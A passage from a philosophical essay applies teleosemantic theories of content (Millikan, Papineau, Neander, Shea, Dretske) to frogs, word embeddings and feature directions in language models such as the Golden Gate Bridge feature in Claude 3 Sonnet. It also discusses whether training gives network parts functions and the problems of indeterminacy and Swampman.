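Papineau uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The other monkeys look up when they hear an eagle call. He supposes, without claiming that real vervets behave this way, that the callers are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every hundred calls follow a real eagle, that a needless glance lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit, and that an escape raises it by 100. A hundred calls then gain 500 units and lose 95, so selection preserves the practice. Only the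 five true calls produce any gain, so only they explain why the monkeys still call. The call therefore means "eagle", and the other 95 calls are errors.

This also deals with the dronefly case, which was a problem for Usher's account. A predator's bee-avoiding state keeps its content however many droneflies trigger it, because avoiding droneflies never did the predator any good. The consumer-based account also doesn't require the state to be a reliable sign of anything. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, draws a comparison with the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

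However, a representation can be false even when the behaviour it guides succeeds. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream is false, because the belief's function was to adapt the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

Many other conditions must hold if a bee is to collect nectar, including gravity and enough oxygen, and a dance doesn't represent those. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, gives a basic version of teleosemantics that excludes them. A representation *R* has the content *p* if and only if:

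1. a norm that derives from *R*'s selection history requires *R* to occur only if *p*; and
2. the same norm pairs each other member of *R*'s family with a different condition.

The second clause rules out oxygen, which must be present for every dance, but not the location of the nectar, which differs from dance to dance.

### Recruitment, response and success at a task

Dretske's 1988 theory starts from the input. A state *indicates* a condition if it carries the information that the condition holds, which for Dretske means making it certain. Learning can then give the state a function. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Because a state of the rat's brain already indicates the light, reward strengthens the link from that state to the pressing movement. The state now has the function of indicating the light, and it misrepresents if it occurs when the light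 is off.

Dretske had already described a problem with this approach in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they misrepresent in this case, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent correctly. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, so selection does not settle which is their function. Dretske's answer was that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same condition, because then no fixed list of nearer causes could be the content. This would deny determinate content to innate perception. He later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement,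 although he still held that only learned content explains behaviour.

Karen Neander (2013, 2017) also bases content on a state's input, but on what causes the state rather than what it indicates. A sensory system has a *response function* if selection favoured it for going into a particular state in response to a particular kind of cause. The state then represents that kind of cause. Both an object and the light it reflects can cause the state, so Neander adds a condition. If selection favoured responding to both, the state represents the object, provided that responding to the light was a means to responding to the object and not the reverse. This asymmetry resembles Fodor's, but selection history explains it. Critics doubt that the extra condition fits Neander's basic idea, and some argue that it still gives the wrong contents in cases such as smell.

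Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the task that a system performs. On his *varitel semantics* (he allows a variety of relations to determine content), three things go together in a representational system:

- The system produces an outcome *robustly*, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has *stabilised* the production of the outcome. A designer's purpose can take the place of this history.
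- Internal components of the system bear *exploitable relations* to the environment, and these relations explain how it achieves the outcome. A component may correlate with a condition, or the relations among several components may mirror relations among things outside, as those on a map do.

On Shea's account, a representation's content is the condition that appears in the best explanation of the system's success at its task. The relation between the representation and that condition must explain the success directly, not through some further correlation. The account does not need a clean division into producer and consumer, so it is easier to apply to systems whose parts are heavily interconnected.

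### What the frog's state represents

These theories give different answers in a case that philosophers have argued over for decades. When a small dark thing moves across a frog's visual field, a state occurs in the frog's brain and the frog snaps at the thing. In the wild, such things are often flies, which the frog can eat, but the frog will also snap at a drifting speck of dirt.

| Account | Question that determines the content | Content of the frog's state | Is snapping at a speck an error? |
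|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What explains the prey-catching system's past success at feeding the frog? | Frog food is there | Yes |
| Papineau | What ensures that this system does its own particular job? | A flying insect is there | Yes |
| Shea | Which correlation directly explains success at the task? | Nearer to food or fly than to small dark thing | Yes |
| Neander | What did selection favour the visual system for responding to? | A small, dark, moving thing is there | No |
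| Dretske | What was the state recruited to indicate? | Unsettled, because the frog has one fixed route to its prey | Unsettled |

The entries for Shea and Dretske apply their general principles to the frog. The correlation with small dark things explains how the frog gets fed only because those things are often flies, so it is not the direct explanation Shea requires. Dretske's argument about the bacteria seems to apply to the frog with little change.

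Neander's answer allows for some error, though less than the others do. If damage to its thalamus makes a frog snap at an experimenter's hand, the state behind the snap occurs without its proper cause and is false. She argues that it would be odd to say a healthy frog is in error when it snaps at a speck, since its visual system is working as it should. Papineau replies that a trait in a healthy animal can fail to perform its function because the environment is unhelpful, as happens with a false alarm. Neander also argues that her answer suits the science of vision, which explains how an animal detects deeper properties, such as being food, by first representing surface features.

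Millikan's answer raises the problem of where to stop adding conditions to the content. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly if a crow is standing nearby, so the condition that explains past success seems to be "uninfected food, with no crow about". Millikan replies that a condition can be part of the content only if the producer can detect it, and frogs cannot detect infections. This makes the input relevant again. Withrington's more recent proposal explicitly requires that what an animal signal represents be among the signal's causes as well as benefit the receiver.

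Papineau limits a representation's content by considering only the function specific to the system that uses it. A heart helps to circulate oxygen by pumping, but only the pumping is specific to the heart, since the lungs may be at fault if oxygen fails to circulate. In the same way, catching flying insects is specific to a frog's prey-catching system, while digesting them is the stomach's job. Bergman objects that nothing else in the frog has the job of avoiding poisonous insects, so by this reasoning the content should be "non-poisonous flying insect".

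### The indeterminacy objection

Fodor argued in 1990 that appeals to function cannot decide between contents such as "fly" and "small dark moving thing". Suppose that where frogs live, all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. If its content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained that content in natural terms.

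Neander identified a related problem that doesn't need a perfect overlap. Selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. The frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch flies, get food and survive, and every link in this chain helped to preserve the detector. Bergman's basic version of teleosemantics therefore allows each link as a content. Manolo Martínez describes the choice as a trade-off between how often the state is true and how much a true occurrence is worth. If 60% of the things a frog snaps at are flies, the content "small dark thing" makes nearly every occurrence of the state true, but a true occurrence is worth only 0.6 of a meal on average. The content "fly" makes only 60% of occurrences true, but each of these is worth a whole meal. The basic theory doesn't determine which to maximise.

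One reply is that the developed theories are more specific than Fodor assumes. Even if flies and small dark things always occur together, the frog's visual system is not causally sensitive to being a fly, so Neander's answer stands. Millikan's stands too, because what feeds the frog is still food. This reply works for each theory separately, but the two still disagree. Other philosophers have tried to include more than one link. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", while Martínez proposes the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which is roughly "fly".

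Bergman accepts the indeterminacy. If the history of the frog's state supports several contents equally, then all of them are candidates, and a correct theory should have this result. The history still rules out some contents, such as airgun pellets, which never helped any frog. Bergman also notes that philosophers who agree about how frogs work and evolved still disagree about what content a theory should assign to the frog's state. He thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. The disagreement could instead arise because Neander wants contents that explain how vision works, while Millikan wants contents that explain why the behaviour benefits the frog. But even then, the content of the frog's state would depend on what we want to explain.

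In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) tests the proposal against three roles that philosophers expect content to play: setting a standard that a state can violate, making sense of the behaviour the state produces, and carrying information about what it represents. He argues that a theory can fill all three roles even if it leaves a state with several candidate contents. He had earlier defended the idea by comparing it to vagueness, as in "tall" or "bald", but now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. He also maintains the indeterminacy does not spread to human beliefs, because inferences connect our beliefs and so narrow down their contents.

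A similar chain applies to the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction responds to certain strings of words in order to register that the text is about the bridge, and it registers this in order to help predict the next words. Saying "in order to" assumes that training can confer functions. Whether the direction's content is more determinate than the frog's may depend on how many later parts of the model use it and how varied their uses are.

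### Consumers inside a network

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps an activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input, and each component reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. Three kinds of component can consume a feature direction:

- A neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of its incoming weights with the vector, like the readers in the five-property example.
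- An attention head copies information from one token's vector to another's. It can use a direction to set how strongly it copies from a given token, or the direction can be part of what it copies.
- The output layer takes a dot product with a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next word.

A researcher's probe uses the activations, but it is not a consumer in this sense because the network never learned to work with it. A consumer-function account therefore excludes contents such as "an odd number of properties is present", which co-variation accounts could not easily exclude. In the five-property example, a probe could recover that content, but none of the network's readers computes it.

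On this view, what a direction represents depends on what its consumers do. If only the output layer reads a direction, and uses it to raise the probability of "Gate", it succeeds when "Gate" comes next, so the direction's content concerns the next word. The consumers of most directions in earlier layers produce further activations instead. Papineau discusses a case of this kind in vision, where one mechanism detects edges and another uses its output to build representations of whole objects. The detector's states represent edges because the second mechanism treats them in ways appropriate to edges.

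Several consumers can together determine a content that none would determine alone. Suppose, to simplify, that three later neurons read the bridge direction. One helps the model write about San Francisco, one about suspension bridges, and one about things painted orange. If the first were the only consumer, the text would only need to concern a San Francisco landmark for that neuron to succeed. For all three to succeed, the text must concern something that fits all three uses, as the Golden Gate Bridge does.

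Papineau uses this point to answer a well-known objection to Millikan. In a story by Paul Pietroski (1992), creatures called kimu acquire a state that red things cause and that leads them to approach whatever is red. At dawn they go uphill to watch the red sunrise, which takes them away from predators called snorf, and the state spreads through the population only because of this protection. Consumer-function accounts imply that the state means "no snorf here", although it responds to redness and the kimu may never have seen a snorf. Papineau answers that the state may well mean "no snorf here" if this is its only use, but that if the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, the success of all these uses would depend on something being red.

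Millikan's theory requires producers and consumers that have developed to cooperate, so a feature's consumer can be in the same network as its producer. Training adjusts both together to reduce a single measure of error, and we can draw the line between them after any layer, which might seem to leave the consumer too little independence. But a frog's eyes and tongue also share a history and serve the same animal. The account needs a standard of success that the producer does not determine. For the frog, the standard is whether it gets food. For a language model that learns to predict text, it is which word actually comes next, a fact about the data that neither the earlier nor the later layers can change.

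The freedom to draw the line between producer and consumer anywhere is a more serious difficulty, because it could make every activation count as a representation. Critics such as Tyler Burge already complain that teleosemantics finds representations in too many places. Even Ramsey's firing pin may qualify. The trigger mechanism produces its movement, the cartridge responds to it, and the gun works as it should only if someone has pulled the trigger. Shea's robustness requirement would exclude the pin, because the gun fires in response to only one kind of input. A language model easily meets that requirement, since it can give the same correct answer to a question in English or in Greek. Under his account, we then check whether each internal component's relation to some condition helps to explain the success, so it does not matter where we draw the line.

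### Word embeddings as a test case

Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based account in detail to one algorithm. A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that stands for a word. According to Umeå University's announcement of an earlier talk by Mallory with the same title, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. Mallory chose it for the talk as a simple starting point, without attention heads or later fine-tuning.

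In one common version of the algorithm, each word *w* has an embedding *v*_w, and each word *c* that can occur near it has a second vector *u*_c. The network takes the dot product *s* = *u*_c · *v*_w and converts it into a probability that *w* and *c* really occurred near each other in the training text. For every real pair, training uses *k* false pairs, in which a random word replaces *c*. Training then adjusts the vectors to raise the probabilities for real pairs and lower them for false ones.

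On this version, the most natural producer is the training process that writes the embedding, and the most natural consumer is the step that multiplies it by the context vectors and makes the prediction. We can calculate what must be true for the consumer to succeed. If the random words appear in proportion to their frequency in the text, the best value of the dot product is

*s* = ln [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*)) ] − ln *k*

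a result that Levy and Goldberg published in 2014. The fraction is the one from the formula for mutual information, applied here to a pair of words. Suppose *k* is 5 and "suspension" occurs near "bridge" 40 times as often as chance would predict. The best dot product is then ln 40 − ln 5 = 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 89 per cent. If the two words occurred together only as often as chance predicts, it would be −1.61, or 17 per cent.

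Mallory argues that the descriptive content of a word embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears, and the calculation supports him. The embedding of "bridge" enables accurate predictions if "suspension" and thousands of other words occur near "bridge" as often as the dot products imply. If every suspension bridge collapsed and the text stayed the same, the predictions would be just as good. Millikan can say that the frog represents food, and not the light that food reflects, because light does not feed a frog. The same reasoning favors text over bridges as what the embedding represents, because success consists in predicting text. This gives her a reply to anyone who argues that the embedding also represents bridges because they help to explain why people write as they do.

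This content can be wrong, though how much error is possible depends on whether it concerns only the training text or how people use words in general. If a rare word occurs only five times in the training text, by chance always near "Tuesday", its embedding may fit that text very well and still be wrong about general usage. If the content concerned only the training text, the embedding would be wrong only where it failed to fit that text. Some errors of this kind will occur in either case, because a few hundred numbers cannot store exact values for tens of thousands of context words.

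Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, and the algorithm supports this distinction. The consumer always takes a dot product with the whole embedding, and no part of the network reads a single entry. As with the pentagon, rotating all the vectors together changes the entries but none of the dot products, so an individual entry has no function of its own. A direction can still have a consistent effect. If the embedding of one word equals that of another plus a vector *d*, then the dot product with each context word *c* changes by *u*_c · *d*. Where this change is 1.1, the first word's tendency to occur near *c* is about three times the second word's. A direction therefore concerns a difference in where words appear, whereas the whole embedding concerns where one word appears.

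The same arithmetic helps explain why Mallory classifies embeddings as *iconic* in Millikan's sense. A set of representations is iconic if transformations of the representations correspond to transformations of what they represent. The bee dance meets this condition because turning the waggle run by some angle turns the represented direction of the nectar by the same angle. Similarly, adding *d* to any word's embedding corresponds to the same change in the contexts where the word appears.

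Finally, Mallory argues that embeddings are *pushmi-pullyu representations*, a term Millikan adapted from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A *descriptive* representation is supposed to match the world, like an inventory of a shopping bag, while a *directive* one is supposed to make the world match it, like a shopping list. A pushmi-pullyu representation does both at once. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan insists that such a representation is simpler than a description plus an instruction, because the call leads straight to the behaviour without the chicks having to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. An embedding seems to work similarly, since it describes a word's contexts and, through a single multiplication, directs the network to give high probabilities to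 the words that belong in those contexts.

The classification may be too broad. Few components of a neural network combine a separate description with a separate goal, so by this reasoning most activations in a language model would also be pushmi-pullyu representations. Embeddings also differ from feature directions because the embedding of "bridge" is the same wherever the word appears. It can be wrong about how the word is generally used, but not about a particular sentence. The bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is active only on some inputs, so each activation can be correct or mistaken about the text at hand.

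## Whether training gives a feature a function

The consumer-based accounts need the parts of a network to have functions, and training is the obvious source. The argument that it supplies them is short:

1. Training changes a network's weights according to how they affect its *loss*, the number that measures its error.
2. If an item persists because of an effect it has, producing that effect is its function.
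3. Some feature directions persist through training because they help to lower the loss.
4. So some feature directions have functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein defend a version of this argument. They compare weights that reduce error to traits that increase fitness, since both tend to persist. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but reply that both processes still create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Their reply seems right, because a selected function depends on why a trait persisted, not on how it first arose. But the comparison with natural selection has other problems.

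### One network and no rivals

Natural selection needs a population. Hearts that pumped well became common because their owners left more offspring than their rivals did. Gradient descent works on a single network. At each step it calculates how the loss *L* would change if a weight *w* rose slightly, and it moves the weight a small distance the other way:

new *w* = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. There are no rival networks, and the calculation concerns a change that hasn't happened yet. A critic could say that training builds a network with foresight, as an engineer would, and never keeps anything because of what it has done.

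This may describe how a weight forms, but it explains less well why the weight persists. Many training runs use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step. If each step removes 0.01 per cent of a weight's value, a weight with no effect on the loss falls to about 0.005 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps. A useful weight survives because the gradient pushes it back whenever decay makes it too small. We can therefore explain its survival by its effect on the loss, as premise 2 requires, without appealing to a population. In a run without weight decay, a weight with no effect on the loss persists because nothing changes it, so its persistence is not evidence that it has a function.

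Teleosemantics has never required a population, as Dretske's rat shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) rely on this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think training resembles learning more clearly than it resembles selection, and they point out that learning is enough to give something a function on some leading theories, including Shea's. Developers also choose between networks when they abandon a failed run or release the best of several versions. But they are choosing whole networks, and their choice doesn't explain why a network has a particular direction.

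### By-products and credit

Premise 3 is harder to establish because useful weights have side effects, just as the heart makes a sound when it pumps blood. Suppose training produced the pentagon, as it did for Elhage and colleagues. Reader 1 fires when properties 2 and 5 are present without property 1. The weights that cause this false firing persist because they help detect property 1 in a plane shared by five properties. The false firing itself raises the loss, and it persists only because it is too rare to be worth removing.

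A whole direction could be a by-product too. Probes can recover linguistic properties that were useless for a model's task, so a direction's presence does not show that training kept it for a purpose. Researchers can test a direction by *ablation*, removing its contribution from the activation vector and checking whether the loss rises. If the loss rises, the direction helps the network now, so it has a function in Cummins's sense. To show that training kept the direction for that reason, researchers would also need evidence from earlier in training, such as the same test on copies of the network saved at different points.

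Another gap in the argument is that training adjusts weights, and a direction is not a weight. We can still credit a direction with an effect on the loss by asking how the loss would change if the activation vector moved slightly along it, but then almost every direction gets some credit. Suppose properties 1 and 2 are both present in the pentagon, and the loss would fall equally for a given increase in either reader's dot product. A step of length *s* along direction 1 raises reader 1's dot product by *s* and reader 2's by 0.309*s*, for a total of 1.309*s*. A step along direction 2 gives the same total. On this input, the direction that gets the most credit lies halfway between them, 36° from each, and stores no property. A step of the same length along it raises each dot product by 0.809*s*, for a total of 1.618*s*.

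Direction 1 differs from other directions because the earlier layer writes property 1 along it, at 0°, and reader 1 reads there. Each set of weights lowers the loss only because the other is in place, and the direction's function is to carry the effect of the first set to the second. Premise 3 is therefore true of a direction if some weights write to it, others read from it, and training kept both for their joint effect. When an SAE assigns a latent to a direction, it provides no evidence that these conditions hold.

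### What the function is directed at

Even if some directions have functions, those functions may not concern anything outside text. In *pre-training*, the main phase of a language model's training, the loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a sentence in the training text ends with a popular falsehood nine times out of ten and with the truth once. A model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, while a model with these probabilities reversed has an average loss of 2.08. Pre-training therefore favours matching the text, including its mistakes.

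*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that the activation vectors and features of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, which is close to Mallory's view of word embeddings. The paper then argues that *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. These would be beliefs rather than facts because, if the people who rate a model's answers share a misconception, they will reward the model for repeating it. The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having representations directed at the world, so its conclusion about content does not imply that these models can do little.

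Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning does more than this. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must have suitable causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. They think language models meet the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told us about it.

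For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so. They think ultimate functions come mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters rank several of the model's answers to each prompt by norms that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an answer's success now depends on how things are, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements. The model can have this function without being reliable, just as an animal's predator detector can have the function of detecting predators even if most of its alarms are false.

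The two papers disagree about which step in a causal chain fixes the function, as philosophers do about the frog. The facts influence the raters' beliefs, which determine the reward. If the raters are right about 95 per cent of the questions, an answer that matches their beliefs always earns the reward, while one that matches the facts earns it only in the 95 per cent of cases where the raters believe those facts. Shea looks for the relation that directly explains success, which here seems to be the match with the raters' beliefs.

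Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters are only instruments, since the developers told them to reward truth. If a factory calibrates a thermometer against a slightly faulty reference, the thermometer's function is still to measure temperature. But on this reply, the function comes from the developers' intentions, and the aim was to find content that doesn't depend on human interpretation.

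Raters' beliefs cannot fix the function when the reward depends on the facts without going through a rater, for instance when training rewards a program for passing its tests. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of recent models that control robots. These models learn from images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements together, and some of their internal states persist because they help to choose actions that turn out well. They also allow that such states may have contents that match no human concept, since the pressures that shaped them were so different from ours.

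### Prediction as a reason to track the world

Pre-training alone might also select for states about the world, if tracking the world is a good way to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model would predict a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that this can happen in narrow domains, such as board games. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in a list, but legal moves depend on the board, so the most efficient way to predict them is to track it. When Li and colleagues edited the activations that encoded the board, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Tracking the board therefore seems to be part of how the model keeps its loss low.

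Othello is an unusually easy case, however, because the moves completely determine the board. "There is a black disc on this square" and "the moves so far put a black disc on this square" are true in exactly the same cases, so it matters little which of them the state represents. It does matter whether a Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge or text about it, because the bridge could close tomorrow without changing any sentence already written about its traffic.

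The reasoning about means also applies to CLIP, a simple vision-language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP acquires functions that concern the world, because it only learns to match images with captions. But recognising a dog in a picture is a good means of finding its caption, just as tracking the board is a good means of predicting the next move. If tracking the board gives rise to a further function, it is hard to see why recognising the dog wouldn't.

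Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire functions from its prompt. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), the language model GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with their numerical screen codes, and then did well at giving codes for other names. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning, citing work that likens it to gradient descent, and accept that the resulting function lasts only as long as the prompt. The geometry of the model's colour terms may also mirror that of the colours, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match grounds content about the world only if the model exploits it to succeed at a task.

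The examples in the prompt set a standard of success, but meeting it doesn't cause any state to persist, because the weights stay fixed and the model gets no feedback on its answer. If these states have a function, it more plausibly comes from the earlier training that gave the model its general ability to follow examples.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it is implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that their words can still be meaningful. He draws on Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some speakers know the bearer of a name and sustain the practice of using it, while others pick the name up from them. Language models can belong only to the second group, but that is enough for a model to refer to the bridge by name. If Grindrod is right, a model's true sentences about the bridge are poor evidence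 that one of its internal directions represents the bridge, because the words could get their meaning from the public language alone.

### Identical weights without the training

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into his exact physical double. The double, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would have any thoughts, because it has never met or learned about anything. Theories based on selected functions also imply that Swampman has no thoughts. None of its parts exist because of what they did in the past, so its states have no functions and hence no content. Many philosophers count this against the theories. Millikan and Papineau have replied that they are describing what content is in the actual world, and that such a theory need not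 match our intuitions about a freak accident.

If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, every activation and steering result would be the same as in the original. Given the same inputs, a co-variation account would assign the bridge direction the same content in both networks, while a historical account would assign it none in the chance copy. An ordinary copy of the model's file differs from the chance copy because its weights result from the original's training.

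Less extreme cases do occur, as when engineers edit weights by hand or average the weights of separately trained models. The pentagon is another case, since one can reach it by training or calculate it with trigonometry. On Shea's account, a designer's purpose could give the calculated pentagon its functions. A chance copy of Claude could also acquire content over time if people kept it running because of its answers.

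The historical account's conclusion about the chance copy is more awkward for networks than for people. We know that any person we meet has a past, but interpretability researchers support their claims by examining weights and activations. If the historical account is right, this evidence can't be conclusive, because the chance copy would pass every test despite having no training history.

### A frozen copy at a new task

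Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it, and people then use it for tasks its training did not cover. Suppose someone freezes the pentagon network and runs it on the altered data described earlier, in which properties 2 and 5 always occur together, on one input in ten. Reader 1 is then a better guide to the pair than to property 1. On a historical account, reader 1's firing still represents property 1, so about 65 per cent of its firings are errors. This verdict is sensible if the network is still supposed to report property 1, but less so if its new owners want to detect the pair and find that reader 1 does this well.

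Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the historical view of function to SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody adjusted the model according to whether the robot succeeded, so they deny that the robot's actions give the model's states any new connection to the world.

One could instead base functions on present use. Researchers who study a released model usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from the tasks that shaped those parts. But then users can change what a state represents, and which of its firings are mistakes, just by wanting something else from the model.

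Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that functions depend on recent selection offers a compromise for models that undergo more training. If a developer fine-tuned Claude only on legal contracts, the bridge direction might survive for a time without helping the model, as blind cave fish keep the remains of eyes. On his view, it would then have lost its old function. A frozen model is no longer undergoing selection, and the proposal leaves open whether its last period of training still counts as recent.

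### Interpretable latents in random networks

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the models' activations on ordinary text. Another language model then described each latent from text that activated it, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions distinguished text that activated the latent from text that didn't. In many settings, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones.

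An SAE could find a direction that is active on the word "bridge" even in a random network. Such a network gives each token a random vector, and long random vectors are nearly at right angles. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. Each token therefore starts with a direction almost to itself, and random layers can scramble these directions without destroying the information. Similar average scores for random and trained networks also don't mean that their latents are equally sophisticated, since a latent for a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are.

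A direction in a random network that is active on "bridge" carries information about that word, so it must have content on a pure co-variation account. It need not have content on a historical account, because no training produced it. The SAE was trained, and its latents plausibly have the function of helping to rebuild activation vectors, but that function belongs to the SAE rather than to the network. High scores for the latents are therefore weak evidence about what the network's own training selected, unless the scores clearly exceed those from a random network.

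The random network has no training history, but it also makes no good use of the direction, since its predictions are useless. The example therefore doesn't show that content requires a history. The chance copy of Claude has no history either, but it uses the bridge direction exactly as Claude does. An account that required only successful use would assign content to the chance copy but not to the random network.

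### Content and self-correction

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) bases the standard of correctness on a system's future learning. He argues that historical theories such as Dretske's have trouble giving a state determinate content while still allowing it to be wrong. On his view, content depends on the system's ability to detect its misrepresentations through prediction errors and do better next time. Suppose a young monkey flees from a coiled rope, notices that the rope never moves, and becomes better at telling ropes from snakes. This revision is a reason to think that the original state represented a snake. Swampman could correct itself in the same way, so it could have contentful states without first acquiring a history.

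A network in training seems to fit this theory well. Suppose the pentagon network is trained to report the five properties, and properties 2 and 5 start to occur together often. Reader 1's false firings would then raise the loss, and further training could raise the number it subtracts to 0.7. As before, this stops it firing for the pair but not for property 1 alone. The correction favours "property 1" as the content over "property 1, or else 2 and 5 together". But the loss determines what counts as an improvement, so training on text corrects a model towards the text. The ability to make these corrections may also not be the network's own, because a separate program calculates the loss and changes the weights.

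The theory is harder to apply once the weights are frozen. If content required an ability to revise the weights, the bridge direction would lose its content when training stopped, although nothing in the network had changed. We could include the corrections that would occur if training resumed, but these depend on the kind of training. More training on text would correct the model towards predicting text, while more human feedback would correct it towards what raters approve of. If we chose the original kind of training because it was the original, the theory would again depend on history.

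A frozen model can still correct itself within a conversation. If it writes a program and then reads that a test failed, it may revise its diagnosis, and its later activations will differ. The correction lasts only while the failure report remains in its input, but people who cannot form new long-term memories also correct mistakes they will soon forget, and we don't conclude that their thoughts lack content. If temporary corrections count, Buckner's theory could apply to the bridge direction, provided that feedback can change when the direction is active. Researchers could test this with a description of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which looks much like the Golden Gate. If the description activated the direction, they could tell the model which bridge it was and check whether the direction stayed inactive on similar descriptions later in the conversation.

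## When a feature's triggers and its effects suggest different contents

Checking whether a description of the Lisbon bridge activates the bridge direction tests the direction's triggers, while the steering experiment tested its effects. A direction can be labeled by either. An *input-based label* describes the text that activates the direction, and an *output-based label* describes how the model's output changes when someone raises or lowers the direction's activation. The two labels agree fairly well for the bridge direction, but for many others they don't, and then it is unclear which label, if either, gives the content.

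### What each label is evidence for

An input-based label summarises what a direction co-varies with, usually over only its strongest activations. This relation matters most in co-variation accounts of content, but what a system can respond to also plays a role in Neander's and Millikan's theories.

An output-based label is evidence about a direction's consumers, but the direction's effect is not by itself its content. On consumer-function accounts, the content of the frog state that causes snapping is the condition under which snapping fulfils its function, not "snap". Steering also doesn't show that training kept a direction for its effect, since the effect may be a by-product, like the sound of the heart.

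The output-based label also depends on the strength of the intervention, as the pentagon shows. If no property is present, the activation vector is (0, 0). After we add direction 1 multiplied by a number *s*, reader 1 gets *s* − 0.309, readers 2 and 5 get 0.309*s* − 0.309, and readers 3 and 4 get −0.809*s* − 0.309. When *s* is 1, as it is when property 1 is present alone, only reader 1 fires. When *s* is ten times 1.618, the largest reading direction 1 has in normal use, readers 2 and 5 fire too, and the label would be "properties 1, 2 and 5". Subtracting more than 0.382 times direction 1 makes readers 3 and 4 fire instead, which gives a third label. Only effects within the normal range could have influenced the loss during training, so only those effects bear on a direction's selected function.

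### The bridge and the bug

Templeton and colleagues checked what triggers the bridge latent by using another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text that activates it). Strong activations closely matched the label, but weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

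They found it harder to measure how reliably text about the bridge activates the latent. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and in each, the bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent.

The researchers had chosen the label from the triggers alone, and they raised the latent in conversations where it was otherwise inactive. This makes the steering result stronger evidence than if they had chosen the label to fit it. But training cannot have kept the direction because it makes the model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. That claim appeared at ten times the latent's normal maximum, and it would be a poor prediction of almost any text. The claim is better evidence that later parts of the model treat the direction as related to the bridge.

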